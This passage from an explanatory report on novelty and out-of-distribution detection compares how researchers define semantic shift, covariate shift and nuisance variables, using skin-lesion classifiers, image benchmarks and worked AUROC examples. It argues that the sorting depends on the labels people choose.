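# Semantic shift, covariate shift and the choice of nuisance variables in novelty detection

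## What are semantic shift, covariate shift and nuisance variables?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. A program that labels photographs, for example, will usually return a label even for a picture unlike any in its training data. A novelty detector runs alongside the program and flags such pictures so that a person can look at them instead. Anomaly detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are closely related tasks, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats them as branches of a single problem.

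Data drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution here is how probable each combination of input and label is. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) strictly defines test data as ID when the joint probability P(x, y) of input x and label y is the same as in training, and as OOD when it differs at all. By that standard almost everything outside a laboratory is OOD, since no two weeks at a clinic bring exactly the same mixture of patients, lighting and diseases. A useful detector has to ignore most such differences and react to a few, and it is difficult to specify which ones.

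### A skin classifier and three unfamiliar photographs

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions to label each lesion benign or malignant. They excluded from the training set any photograph that showed a ruler, a colour chart or an ink mark. Suppose a clinic uses such a classifier and receives three pictures: a mole photographed with a new camera, a mole with a surgeon's ink line beside it, and a patch of psoriasis, a disease absent from the training photographs. Which should a novelty detector flag?

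One might hope to answer by asking which of them cause mistakes, but all three can.

A change of camera can make a network less accurate. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tests a network on 350 lesions, each photographed both through a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier that suppresses reflections from the skin) and as an ordinary close-up. The network, which was trained on dermatoscope images, labelled 79.7% of the dermatoscope images correctly and 68.9% of the close-ups, and the number of cancers and precancers it missed rose from 23 to 77 out of 195. A change of hospital can have a larger effect. *NeuroPlast* describes a model trained on images from Vienna that recognised 45.2% of melanomas there and 18.6% in images from Barcelona, although hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so the camera may not be the cause.

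Ink can mislead a network just as badly. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved for medical use in Europe on photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, taken with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. The network classified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign without ink, but only 45.8% of the same moles with ink. When the researchers cropped the ink out, the figure rose to 97.2%. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training data were marked with ink more often than benign moles, so the network learned to associate ink with cancer.

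The evidence on unseen diseases comes from a 2019 competition, analysed in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). Contestants trained their algorithms on eight categories of lesion. The test set also contained conditions outside those categories, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, and the 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of the images of these conditions as malignant. The algorithms are now old, but it is still normal in dermatology to encounter conditions missing from the training data. In the dataset used in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of rarer ones made up the rest.

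The possible remedies differ. A classifier could in principle read the mole correctly through the new camera, and the clinic would much prefer that to an alarm. But a classifier that can only choose among eight diseases will always be wrong about psoriasis if psoriasis isn't one of them. This is why most researchers, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, want detectors to flag new classes and classifiers to cope with everything else. The survey makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want to reject any departure from the training distribution. To cover both policies, it offers a wider definition, in which a detector should find inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" must refer to the people who deploy the model, since the model itself has no wants.

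*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a third policy, called failure detection, which counts an image as OOD if the classifier gets it wrong and as ID if it gets it right. The same image of an inked mole could then be OOD for one network and ID for a better one.

### How a detector scores an input

A neural network turns a photograph into numbers in stages. The numbers from the later stages are called features. There are often several hundred per picture, and pictures with the same label tend to have similar features. The last step converts the features into a probability for each label. Novelty detectors use either the probabilities or the features.

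Research on OOD detection began with the classifier's output probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these (softmax is the formula that makes them add up to 1), and it serves as the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives a photograph 0.97 for benign and 0.03 for malignant, its confidence is 0.97 and the method treats the photograph as ordinary, whereas at 0.55 and 0.45 the confidence is only 0.55 and the method treats it as strange. Guha Roy and colleagues explain that the method assumes a trained network will be less confident on OOD inputs. This assumption often fails, and a network may assign a probability close to 1 to a picture of something absent from its training data.

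Distance-based detectors look at the features instead. One simple version measures how far the features of a new photograph lie from those of the nearest training photographs. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, summarises a training class by the mean μ of its features and by their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary and vary together. For a photograph with features z the distance is

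√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are common in training. Suppose the only features are brightness, with a standard deviation of 10 among the training photographs, and irregularity of the lesion's border, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are uncorrelated. A photograph 5 units brighter than average is then half a standard deviation from the mean, while one whose border is 5 units more irregular than average is five standard deviations from it. A different training set or different features could reverse which photograph is farther from the mean.

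Any score needs a threshold τ, which somebody has to choose. If s(x) measures how strange input x is, the detector flags x when s(x) > τ. (In many papers, high scores mean that the input is familiar, so the inequality is reversed.) A lower threshold catches more strange pictures but also sends more ordinary ones to the doctor.

Researchers compare detectors mostly by two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher novelty score than a random ID input; 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

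Suppose a detector gives 20 ID photographs the whole-number strangeness scores from 1 to 20, and gives four OOD photographs the scores 6.5, 14.5, 25 and 30. The OOD photograph at 6.5 scores higher than 6 of the ID photographs, the one at 14.5 scores higher than 14, and the other two score higher than all 20. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 60 of the 20 × 4 = 80 possible ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. To accept 95% of the ID photographs, the threshold must let through the 19 with the lowest scores. It then also accepts the OOD photographs at 6.5 and 14.5, which are two of the four, so FPR95 is 50%.

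Both figures depend on a prior decision about which photographs count as ID and which as OOD. Suppose the photographs scoring 25 and 30 show ordinary moles with ink beside them, and the ones scoring 6.5 and 14.5 show psoriasis. If the clinic now decides that inked moles are ID, the detector and its scores don't change, but there are now 22 ID photographs and two OOD ones. That makes 44 pairs, of which only 6 + 14 = 20 are in the right order. AUROC drops to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, and FPR95 rises to 100%.

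### Covariate shift

The most common way to draw up such a key is to distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. The term "covariate shift" comes from statistics, where a covariate is a variable used to predict another. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) examined surveys and experiments in which the covariate's distribution differs between the sample and the population. For instance, a survey may reach too many old people, and a line fitted to the answers may then describe the whole population badly.

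Machine-learning papers state the definition as a pair of conditions. The distribution of inputs changes, so P(x) in testing differs from P(x) in training, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, remains the same. The second condition is what makes the statistical remedy work. An average loss over the population is a sum over x and y of the loss times P(y|x) times p_pop(x), where p_pop is the density of x in the population. One can rewrite it as an average over the sample by multiplying each observation by

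w(x) = p_pop(x) / p_sample(x),

because P(y|x) is common to both and cancels. Observations of a kind that the survey reached too rarely get a larger weight. Shimodaira proved that this ratio is the best weight in large samples when the statistical model has the wrong form, for example when someone fits a straight line to a curved relation. When the model has the right form, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. Covariate shift in this original sense is therefore something to correct for, and sometimes it needs no correction.

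In the skin example, the new camera is the standard case of covariate shift, since it changes the picture but not whether a lesion is a melanoma. Ink on the skin usually counts as covariate shift too. Anthony and colleagues classify it that way, although they count ink on factory-made pills as a semantic shift.

Vision researchers nonetheless use the term more broadly. Shimodaira's weights work only if the sample contains some inputs of every kind found in the population. If no training photograph has ink on it, p_sample(x) is zero for inked photographs, and reweighting the others can't make up for their absence. The original definition also concerns whole populations, whereas a detector judges one image at a time. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) therefore adapts the definition to say that an image shows covariate shift if at least one of its covariates differs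 from that of every training image. It lists four covariates, which are the imaging view, image quality, the acquisition protocol (including any preprocessing) and the patient's group.

The last item on that list is harder to classify as a covariate shift. The survey argues that a change in these factors would not change the class of the target, which is true of any one lesion. But P(y|x) is the probability of a class given the image, and two spots that look the same may well carry different risks in a child and in an 80-year-old man. In the competition that Combalia and colleagues analysed, algorithms that received the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion as well as the image had a mean accuracy of 56%, against 50% for those that received only the image. This modest gain is consistent with the view that the image alone does not fully determine the diagnosis. A new group of patients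 may therefore change P(y|x) as well as P(x), so whether a given change is a covariate shift has to be checked case by case.

### Semantic shift

Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose correct label is not among the training labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky write Y_tr for the set of training labels and Y_te for the set of test labels, and under semantic shift the two sets have no labels in common. Psoriasis is the standard example here, provided that the labels are disease names and psoriasis is not one of them. If the only labels are "benign" and "malignant", psoriasis arguably already has a correct label.

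Other formulas for semantic shift do not all cover the same cases. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines it as a change in P(y), the overall frequency of the labels. Read literally, that includes a clinic that sees twice as many melanomas as the training hospital but no new diseases. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids this problem by classing changes in the frequencies of known classes as label shift and reserving semantic shift for novel classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. This mirrors covariate shift but fits psoriasis poorly, since photographs of a new disease usually look different from the old photographs and so change P(x) as well. The definition by label sets avoids this problem and matches how most experimenters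 build a test, by holding some classes back from training and showing them to the detector later.

In a separate classification, OOD data are near or far depending on their distance from the training data, which papers measure in different ways.

### Factors of variation and nuisance variables

A factor of variation is a property that can differ between inputs, such as shape, colour, camera or background. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides these factors into semantic features s and covariate features c. It assumes that s and c together determine the image, while s alone determines the label. A change in s is a semantic shift, and a change in c is a covariate shift. For skin photographs, s would include the features that make a lesion a melanoma, and c would include the lighting.

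The scheme is clear once someone has assigned each factor to its group. In its experiments, the paper treats style, lighting and artificial image alterations as covariates, and it invites later researchers to change this list to suit their needs.

A nuisance variable is a factor of variation that the user wants the system to ignore. The term comes from statistics, where a nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that one must account for to reach an answer but does not want to know for its own sake. If a doctor measures thirty moles of a certain kind to estimate their average diameter, the doctor also needs to estimate how much the diameters vary, but only to work out how far off the average might be. The variance is then the nuisance parameter. If a manufacturer of calipers measures one mole thirty times to see how much the readings scatter, the manufacturer wants to know the variance,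 and the mole's true diameter is the nuisance. Both cases can use the normal distribution, whose formula contains a mean and a variance but does not determine which one is the nuisance.

The same goes for photographs of moles. A dermatologist wants the classifier to ignore the camera, while an auditor checking whether a clinic used only approved cameras wants to identify the camera and ignore the moles. Ink is harder to categorize because a single clinic may want a diagnosis that doesn't depend on ink but also, as long as its classifier mistakes inked moles for cancer, a warning whenever a picture contains ink.

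### The thesis and its rival

This report tests the thesis that sorting variations into nuisance and novelty is a choice about representation (the features people or programs use to describe and compare inputs), and that people make this choice based on their purposes and values. No amount of training data contains the answer.

The opposing view is that something other than preference determines which differences matter. This could be performance on the task, the stability of a relation across environments, or real kinds in the world, such as diseases. On this view, someone who treated melanoma as a difference to ignore, like camera settings, would be making a factual mistake about skin.

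## How do researchers sort out-of-distribution data, and do the sortings agree?

Researchers who work on the same images often sort them differently, which suggests that the data don't settle which differences count as new. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) name "confusing terminologies" as one obstacle to comparing detectors, and they found no consistent pattern in the test data of more than 100 recent papers. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the sorting is a matter of choice, because people disagree about facts too. We also need to know whether more measurement could end the disagreement.

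Most of the experiments use the same few image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds, dogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred other classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### New classes and new conditions

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides OOD data into semantic and non-semantic shift. Under semantic shift, the test and training data share no labels. Under non-semantic shift, the classes stay the same but the objects appear in another form, such as a cartoon or a sketch. Both kinds count as OOD, and the detector estimates a single yes-or-no variable for whether a picture comes from the training distribution, without identifying the reason.

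Hsu and colleagues tested this division on DomainNet, which contains images of 345 classes in several forms, including photographs and sketches. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes. Photographs of the other 172 then show only semantic shift, sketches of the 173 known classes show only non-semantic shift, and sketches of the other 172 show both. Their detector reached an AUROC of 69.8% on photographs of new classes, 84.5% on sketches of known classes and 89.1% on sketches of new classes. Maximum softmax probability reached 75.1%, 75.5% and 81.8% on the same three sets. The 84.5% is a success if the user wants sketches flagged, but a failure if the user wants a sketched dog recognised as a dog.

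The sketched dog is ID under the majority view reported in the survey by Yang and colleagues, because its label is known. By contrast, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* classifies changes of background and sensor as covariate shift and counts them as OOD.

The two readings can conflict within a single paper. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is a picture of a car shown to an animal classifier. If the training set contains only sharp photographs, heavily blurred photographs of dogs also meet this definition, because they lie where the training distribution has almost no probability. Yet Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is a known label. Their formula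 considers pictures and labels jointly, but they classify the blurry dog by its label alone.

For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a document into semantic features, which correlate strongly with the label, and background features, whose statistics don't depend on the label. Film reviews on IMDB and book reviews on GoodReads use much the same words of praise but differ in the rest of their vocabulary, so moving from one site to the other is a background shift. Real changes often involve both kinds of feature, and the paper classifies these by whichever shift is more prominent. Under this definition, surgical ink would count as a semantic feature in any set of skin photographs where it correlates strongly with melanoma.

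In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) define semantic and covariate shift without using labels. They blur an image x with a filter l to keep the broad shapes and shading, x_L = l(x), then subtract the blurred image from the original to get the fine detail, x_H = x − l(x). Semantic shift changes P(x_L) while leaving P(x_H | x_L) roughly the same, and covariate shift changes P(x_H | x_L) while leaving P(x_L) roughly the same.

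This formula is attractive because a computer can check it, but it gives strange answers. If you add 20 to the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, the blurred version also rises by 20, because a blur averages neighbouring pixels. The difference between the two, x_H, doesn't change. As long as fine detail doesn't depend on overall brightness, the formula therefore counts a brighter room as a semantic shift. But Viviers and colleagues give lighting as an example of covariate shift, and they want detectors to catch covariate shifts "affecting all frequency bands".

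Wang and colleagues treat semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes, so an image can be shifted along either, both or neither. They describe an image by attributes such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak, and divide these into semantic attributes Y_S and covariate attributes Y_C on the same principle as the s and c of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For a driving system trained on cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and darkness is a covariate shift. Wang and colleagues want to detect both, since the system may perform badly in the dark even if it was trained on every kind of object there. They acknowledge that there is "no uniquely optimal framing" of distribution shift.

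### Three formulas for semantic shift

These schemes all use the term "semantic shift" or a similar one, but they define it differently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) and *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) define it as a change in P(y). Hsu and colleagues and *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang and colleagues) define it by disjoint label sets. Wang and colleagues start from a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed.

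A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and every picture clearly shows which animal it is.

| What the test set contains | P(y) changes | Label sets are disjoint | P(y given x) changes, P(x) does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | yes | no | no |
| 50% foxes, 25% cats, 25% dogs | yes | no | no |
| Only foxes | yes | yes | no |
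| The old pictures, with the names "cat" and "dog" swapped | no | no | yes |

No row has three yeses. The mixture with 50% foxes is the most realistic of the four, since a deployed system usually encounters new classes mixed with old ones, but it fails the disjoint-labels test because it still contains cats and dogs. The foxes also can't satisfy the last formula, because P(y|x) in training is P(x, y) divided by P(x), which is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a picture that never occurs in training.

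Tian, Shen and colleagues noticed this difficulty in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (2021). They use "concept shift" for a change in P(y|x) and remark that in images it rarely happens without a change in P(x). They therefore require only that P(x) stay approximately equal, in the sense that superficial statistics such as style may carry over. Other researchers also qualify their definitions in words. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that P(y) must change to the extent that new classes appear. *ImageNet-OOD* applies its rule to each image separately, so every fox is OOD and every cat is ID, whatever the mixture of images.

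With these repairs, the three definitions mostly agree on foxes. The conflict matters little in a benchmark that holds whole classes out of training. It would matter more in a clinic, where familiar diseases can become more common and doctors can change the criteria that separate two diagnoses, even when no new disease appears.

### Near and far

Other schemes sort OOD data by distance from the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls samples near-OOD if their features are close to the training set and far-OOD if they are far from it. It also counts dogs and cats as OOD if they look very different from those in training, including breeds missing from the training set. Most label-based schemes would class those animals as in-distribution.

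In 2020, Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier confuses OOD data with ID data. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) computes it separately for each ID class and records the lowest and highest values for each pair of datasets. It calls a pair far when both values exceed 6.5, near when both fall below 6.5, and "near & far" when only the highest exceeds 6.5. Its researchers chose this threshold by hand to separate the datasets.

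Several papers sort OOD data by the meaning of the labels. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) calls data near when both labels and styles resemble those in training, and far when both differ. It adds "adjacent" OOD data, which overlap with the training data as much as possible, such as the same face with a different expression. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) sorts classes from ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365 into ID and OOD by their semantic similarity to the training set. This similarity can be computed in more than one way, and the measured performance of detectors depended on which of the resulting benchmarks was used.

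Some papers also use "near" and "far" to distinguish kinds of shift. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of *OpenOOD v1.5*, classes data as near-OOD if they show only semantic shift and as far-OOD if they also show an obvious covariate shift. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues adopt the same rule. *MultiOOD* (2024), a benchmark that includes video, applies it by splitting the classes of one dataset to get near-OOD data and taking far-OOD data from another dataset.

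By that rule, a known class under new conditions is neither near nor far, because it isn't OOD. Tian and colleagues nonetheless list corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures as near-OOD. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) counts data with either a semantic or a background shift as near-OOD, and the type of shift affects how detectors rank. Its own detector did rather poorly on semantic shift but beat all the others on background shift, where some of them did worse than guessing. The background test applied a film-review classifier to Yelp reviews, which are longer and contain more clues. The researchers suspect that this made the classifier more confident on the OOD text than on in-distribution text.

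### Is near-OOD hard, or is "near" a name for hard?

Researchers commonly report that near-OOD data are harder to detect than far-OOD data. Whether this is an empirical finding depends on how they chose the near-OOD data.

For CIFAR, *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts test sets by what the pictures show. Other photographs of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues judged that 1,000 diverse classes made such a sorting "hard or ambiguous", so they called the test sets that detectors found difficult near and the easier ones far. They later report that near-OOD "remains more challenging" on ImageNet-1K. Every detector in their results scores lower on the near group. Maximum softmax probability, for instance, reaches 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group. But sorting the test sets by difficulty guaranteed that near scores would be lower,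 at least on average and for the detectors they had inspected.

The comparison is still somewhat informative, because the gap could have been small, or a detector not used in the sorting could have reversed it. Zhang and colleagues reused the groups for a smaller task with 200 ImageNet classes, where one detector, RankFeat, scored higher on near data (56.9%) than on far data (38.2%).

The CIFAR results are a better test, since nobody used difficulty to form the groups. When CIFAR-10 is the training set, near data are usually harder, as expected. When CIFAR-100 is the training set, maximum softmax probability scores 80.3% on near data and 77.8% on far data. At least six other detectors that work on a ready-trained classifier also score lower on far data, though for some the difference is tiny. A method that trains on examples of OOD pictures scores 88.3% on near data and 81.4% on far data,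 which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a resemblance between those examples and one of the near test sets.

Difficulty also varies with the model. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that detectors built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, tend to be stronger on far data, while an ordinary classifier can be good at near data. They take their ImageNet test sets from *OpenOOD v1.5*, where Zhang and colleagues called some sets near because detectors struggled with them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues present those same sets as examples of semantic shift without covariate shift. Anthony and colleagues found that similarity to the region of interest can make detection easier rather than harder.

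Tian and colleagues object that a measure of difficulty gives no information about the intrinsic character of the data. They sorted the classes of CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how close their names are to the names in CIFAR-10, using numerical representations of words learned from Wikipedia and news text. For example, "pickup truck" is close to "truck", but "sunflowers" is not. Detection became easier as the distance between the names grew. This supports the common belief that more distant classes are easier to detect, and the reasoning is not circular because the word distances do not depend on any detector. However, the distances depend on how people write about things, so a botanist's description of the same pictures might put the classes in a different order.

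### Four pictures under eight schemes

To see where the schemes conflict, suppose a detector trained on CIFAR-10 is given a sharp photograph of a bottle, a blurred photograph of a dog, a photograph of a house number, and a sharp photograph of a dog whose breed is missing from the training set. The table applies each scheme's stated rule to these images. The entry for background and semantic features applies a rule for text to images.

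| Scheme | Bottle | Blurred dog | House number | Dog of an unseen breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label sets (Hsu and colleagues) | semantic shift, OOD | non-semantic shift, OOD | both shifts, OOD | non-semantic shift, OOD |
| Confusion log probability | near if often mistaken for a known class | no answer | far if rarely mistaken for a known class | no answer |
| Known or new class, then content or style (Zhang and colleagues; Humblot-Renaux and colleagues) | near-OOD | ID | far-OOD | ID |
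| Two axes (Wang and colleagues) | semantic | covariate | both | covariate |
| Covariate and concept shift (Tian and colleagues) | concept shift, near-OOD | covariate shift, near-OOD | both shifts, far-OOD | covariate shift by the formula, though the style is familiar |
| Image frequencies (Viviers and colleagues) | semantic | covariate | probably both | semantic if its outline or colouring is new |
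| Background and semantic features (*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*) | semantic | background | whichever is more prominent | background |
| Feature distance (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*) | OOD, near or far by distance | OOD if it looks very different | OOD, probably far | OOD |

The bottle and the house number are OOD under every scheme that covers them, but the dogs are harder to sort. Confusion log probability doesn't apply to them, because a classifier that calls a blurred dog a dog hasn't confused it with another class. The other schemes disagree about the blurred dog because they differ on whether a detector should react to blur. Better measurement or a larger dataset wouldn't settle this, since nobody disputes what the picture shows or how sharp it is.

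An ordinary detector can't be relied on to do the sorting either, because it returns only a single number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, under mild conditions, different OOD distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Under the Mahalanobis distance, for example, an unusually bright photograph of a mole can get exactly the same score as a photograph of a mole with an unusually irregular border. In experiments with CIFAR-10, several detectors separated ID from OOD pictures well, but their scores were much less useful for telling different kinds of OOD pictures apart.

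### Degrees instead of kinds

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that these schemes go wrong by drawing lines. It compares the problem to the Sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no particular grain seems to turn the heap into a non-heap. Similarly, the researchers say, no exact amount of difference makes a picture OOD. They propose measuring how different a picture is instead of deciding whether it is OOD.

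Labels create many borderline cases. Some benchmarks treat "African bush elephant" as new although "African elephant" is a training class. Labels can also overlap, as "corn" and "food" do, or omit something in the picture. For example, a picture labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is a training class.

To measure the degree of each kind of shift, the researchers start from CLIP, which turns a picture or a caption into a list of l numbers and places matching pictures and captions close together. They multiply this list, f, by a square matrix W and split the result into a semantic half (the first l/2 numbers) and a covariate half (the rest). W is orthogonal, so it rotates the list without losing information.

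They learn W from text. Each training step uses a standard caption and two altered ones. If the standard caption is "a sketch of a dog", for example, a semantic change could give "a sketch of a truck" and a covariate change "a blurry photo of a dog". Writing T for the features of the standard caption, T′ for those of the semantic change and T″ for those of the covariate change, the loss for the semantic half is

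L_sem = dist(T_sem, T″_sem) − dist(T_sem, T′_sem) + α,

where dist is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and α is a fixed margin. The loss falls as the semantic half puts the sketched dog closer to the blurry dog and farther from the sketched truck. The loss for the covariate half does the reverse. Since CLIP uses the same space for captions and pictures, the researchers then apply W to pictures.

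The split tracks class names well. Matching pictures to names with all of CLIP's features gave 70.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The semantic half alone gave 67.5%, and the covariate half gave 7.3%, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

The researchers then measure two distances from each test picture to ImageNet-1K, one in each half. To reduce noise, they measure to the tenth-nearest training picture rather than the nearest. They divide each distance into eight levels to make a grid of 64 cells, then sort 11.6 million pictures from the larger collection ImageNet-21K into those cells. They call the result IS-OOD, for Incremental Shift. The cell with the least shift of both kinds holds 472,201 pictures, while the cell with the least semantic and the most covariate shift holds none. In this collection, then, unusual styles and unusual subjects tend to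 occur together.

The researchers tested eight detectors on the grid. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. A nearest-neighbour detector gained 6.6 points per level on average, and maximum softmax probability gained 5.6. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only 1.3 and 0.8 points, so they apparently respond to something other than semantic shift. Covariate shift had a smaller effect, but seven of the eight detectors became worse at recognising new subjects as the conditions became more unusual. Borderline pictures also lowered the usual scores. Maximum softmax probability had a mean AUROC of 68.0% on the whole of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the part with larger semantic shifts.

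Because ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, the researchers also generated pictures with an image model. This second dataset, Syn-IS, combines ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as stained glass, watercolour and papercut, and has 5,000 pictures in each of the 64 cells. On this dataset, the effect of covariate shift changed sign for many detectors, and five of the eight now did better as the style became stranger. The Mahalanobis detector gained 2.9 points per level of covariate shift and 2.7 points per level of semantic shift.

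The researchers' explanation is that a mild change of style obscures the subject, while an extreme one is itself a novelty. That is plausible, but the researchers also think detectors may pick up on traces that the image generator leaves in its pictures. On either account, a detector's response to covariate shift depends on which covariates the test changes and by how much.

A grid of degrees is an improvement for anyone studying detectors because it shows borderline cases without forcing them into one category. But a clinic still has to decide which cells should trigger an alarm. The researchers make a similar decision when they assume that a good detector should respond strongly to semantic shift and hardly at all to covariate shift.

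The researchers call CLIP a "referee" in this scheme, but they decide which differences count as semantic and which as covariate when they choose which words in the captions to vary as labels and which to vary as covariates, such as style. They took the semantic words from the labels of ImageNet-21K, which include "beach" and "snow", and they note that other datasets might treat both as background. Their list of styles for Syn-IS includes "nautical", "space" and "metropolis", which sound at least as much like subjects as "beach" does. They also removed styles that distorted the semantic content too much, which requires deciding beforehand what the semantic content is.

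The researchers argue that their method involves less subjective bias than removing doubtful pictures by hand. They are partly right, because the method applies a single published rule to millions of pictures, and anyone can inspect or replace the word lists. But people still have to use judgement in choosing those lists. If another team removed "beach" from the labels and added "on a beach" to the styles, training would produce a different W, and the same holiday photographs could fall in a different part of the grid.

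## Does the type of shift depend on the labels one chooses?

Yes, as a simple example shows. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same training pictures, which show red cubes and red spheres, and both then receive a picture of a blue cube. Ann labels pictures by shape, so the new picture shows a known class, "cube", in an unfamiliar colour, which is a covariate shift. Ben labels pictures by colour, and his only training label was "red", so the new picture shows a new class, "blue", which is a semantic shift.

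No formula can always classify a shift correctly as "covariate" or "semantic" from the distributions of the training and test pictures alone. Ann and Ben would enter the same two distributions and get the same answer, but the right answers differ, so the formula would be wrong for at least one of them. This is true however the formula works, and more pictures wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that both distributions are known exactly.

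The training pictures do give a clue about which labels the collector had in mind, since nobody collects only red objects in order to sort by colour. But this clue is easy to remove. If the training set also contains yellow cubes and yellow spheres, Ann and Ben each have two sensible classes, and they still disagree about the blue cube.

In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result about two environments with the same distribution of images but different labelling rules. Any sample of unlabelled images is equally probable in both environments, so a test on that sample has the same chance of giving any particular answer under either rule. If the two rules are equally likely beforehand, no such test can have an error rate below 1/2.

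Lamaakal and colleagues study rules that change while a system is in use. The operator of a driving system may split the class "vehicle" into passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles because each needs a different response, or a factory may change the tolerance beyond which a part is defective. The correct labels can change even when the images do not. They therefore give their system the old and new definitions in words, along with a few images labelled under the new one. The definitions describe what changed, and the images help locate the new boundary.

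Viviers and colleagues try to define the two shifts by coarse and fine image detail, and the same argument applies. They add that their definitions hold in a supervised setting with predefined targets, but the targets do not appear in the formulas, so changing them can't change the result, and Ann and Ben would again get the same answer.

### Finer and coarser labels

Ann and Ben disagree about which property to label. People can also agree on the property but divide it more or less finely. An unseen breed of dog is a new class for a kennel club that labels dogs by breed, but not for somebody who labels them all "dog". At the extremes, no object can belong to a new class if the only label is "thing", and every unfamiliar dog belongs to a new class if each dog has its own label.

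Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026), build this dependence into a definition. For each training class i they take the mean μᵢ of its inputs, and they define the semantic difference space as everything that one can reach by combining the differences between the means:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}.

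The covariate space consists of all directions at right angles to S.

In the training set with yellow objects, each picture can be described by two numbers. The first is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and the second is 1 for red and −1 for yellow. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean cube is (1, 0), the mean sphere is (−1, 0), the mean red object is (0, 1) and the mean yellow object is (0, −1). Ann's labels separate cubes from spheres, so the difference between her class means is (2, 0), which makes shape the semantic direction and colour the covariate one. Ben's labels separate red objects from yellow ones, so the difference between his class means is (0, 2). The two directions exchange roles, although every picture still has the same two numbers.

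The labels also affect what a trained network can detect. Long and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier whose classes follow Gaussian distributions. After training converges, two groups of inputs whose means differ only in the covariate space give the same distribution of outputs, however large the difference. Long and colleagues then test whether anything similar happens in ordinary neural networks.

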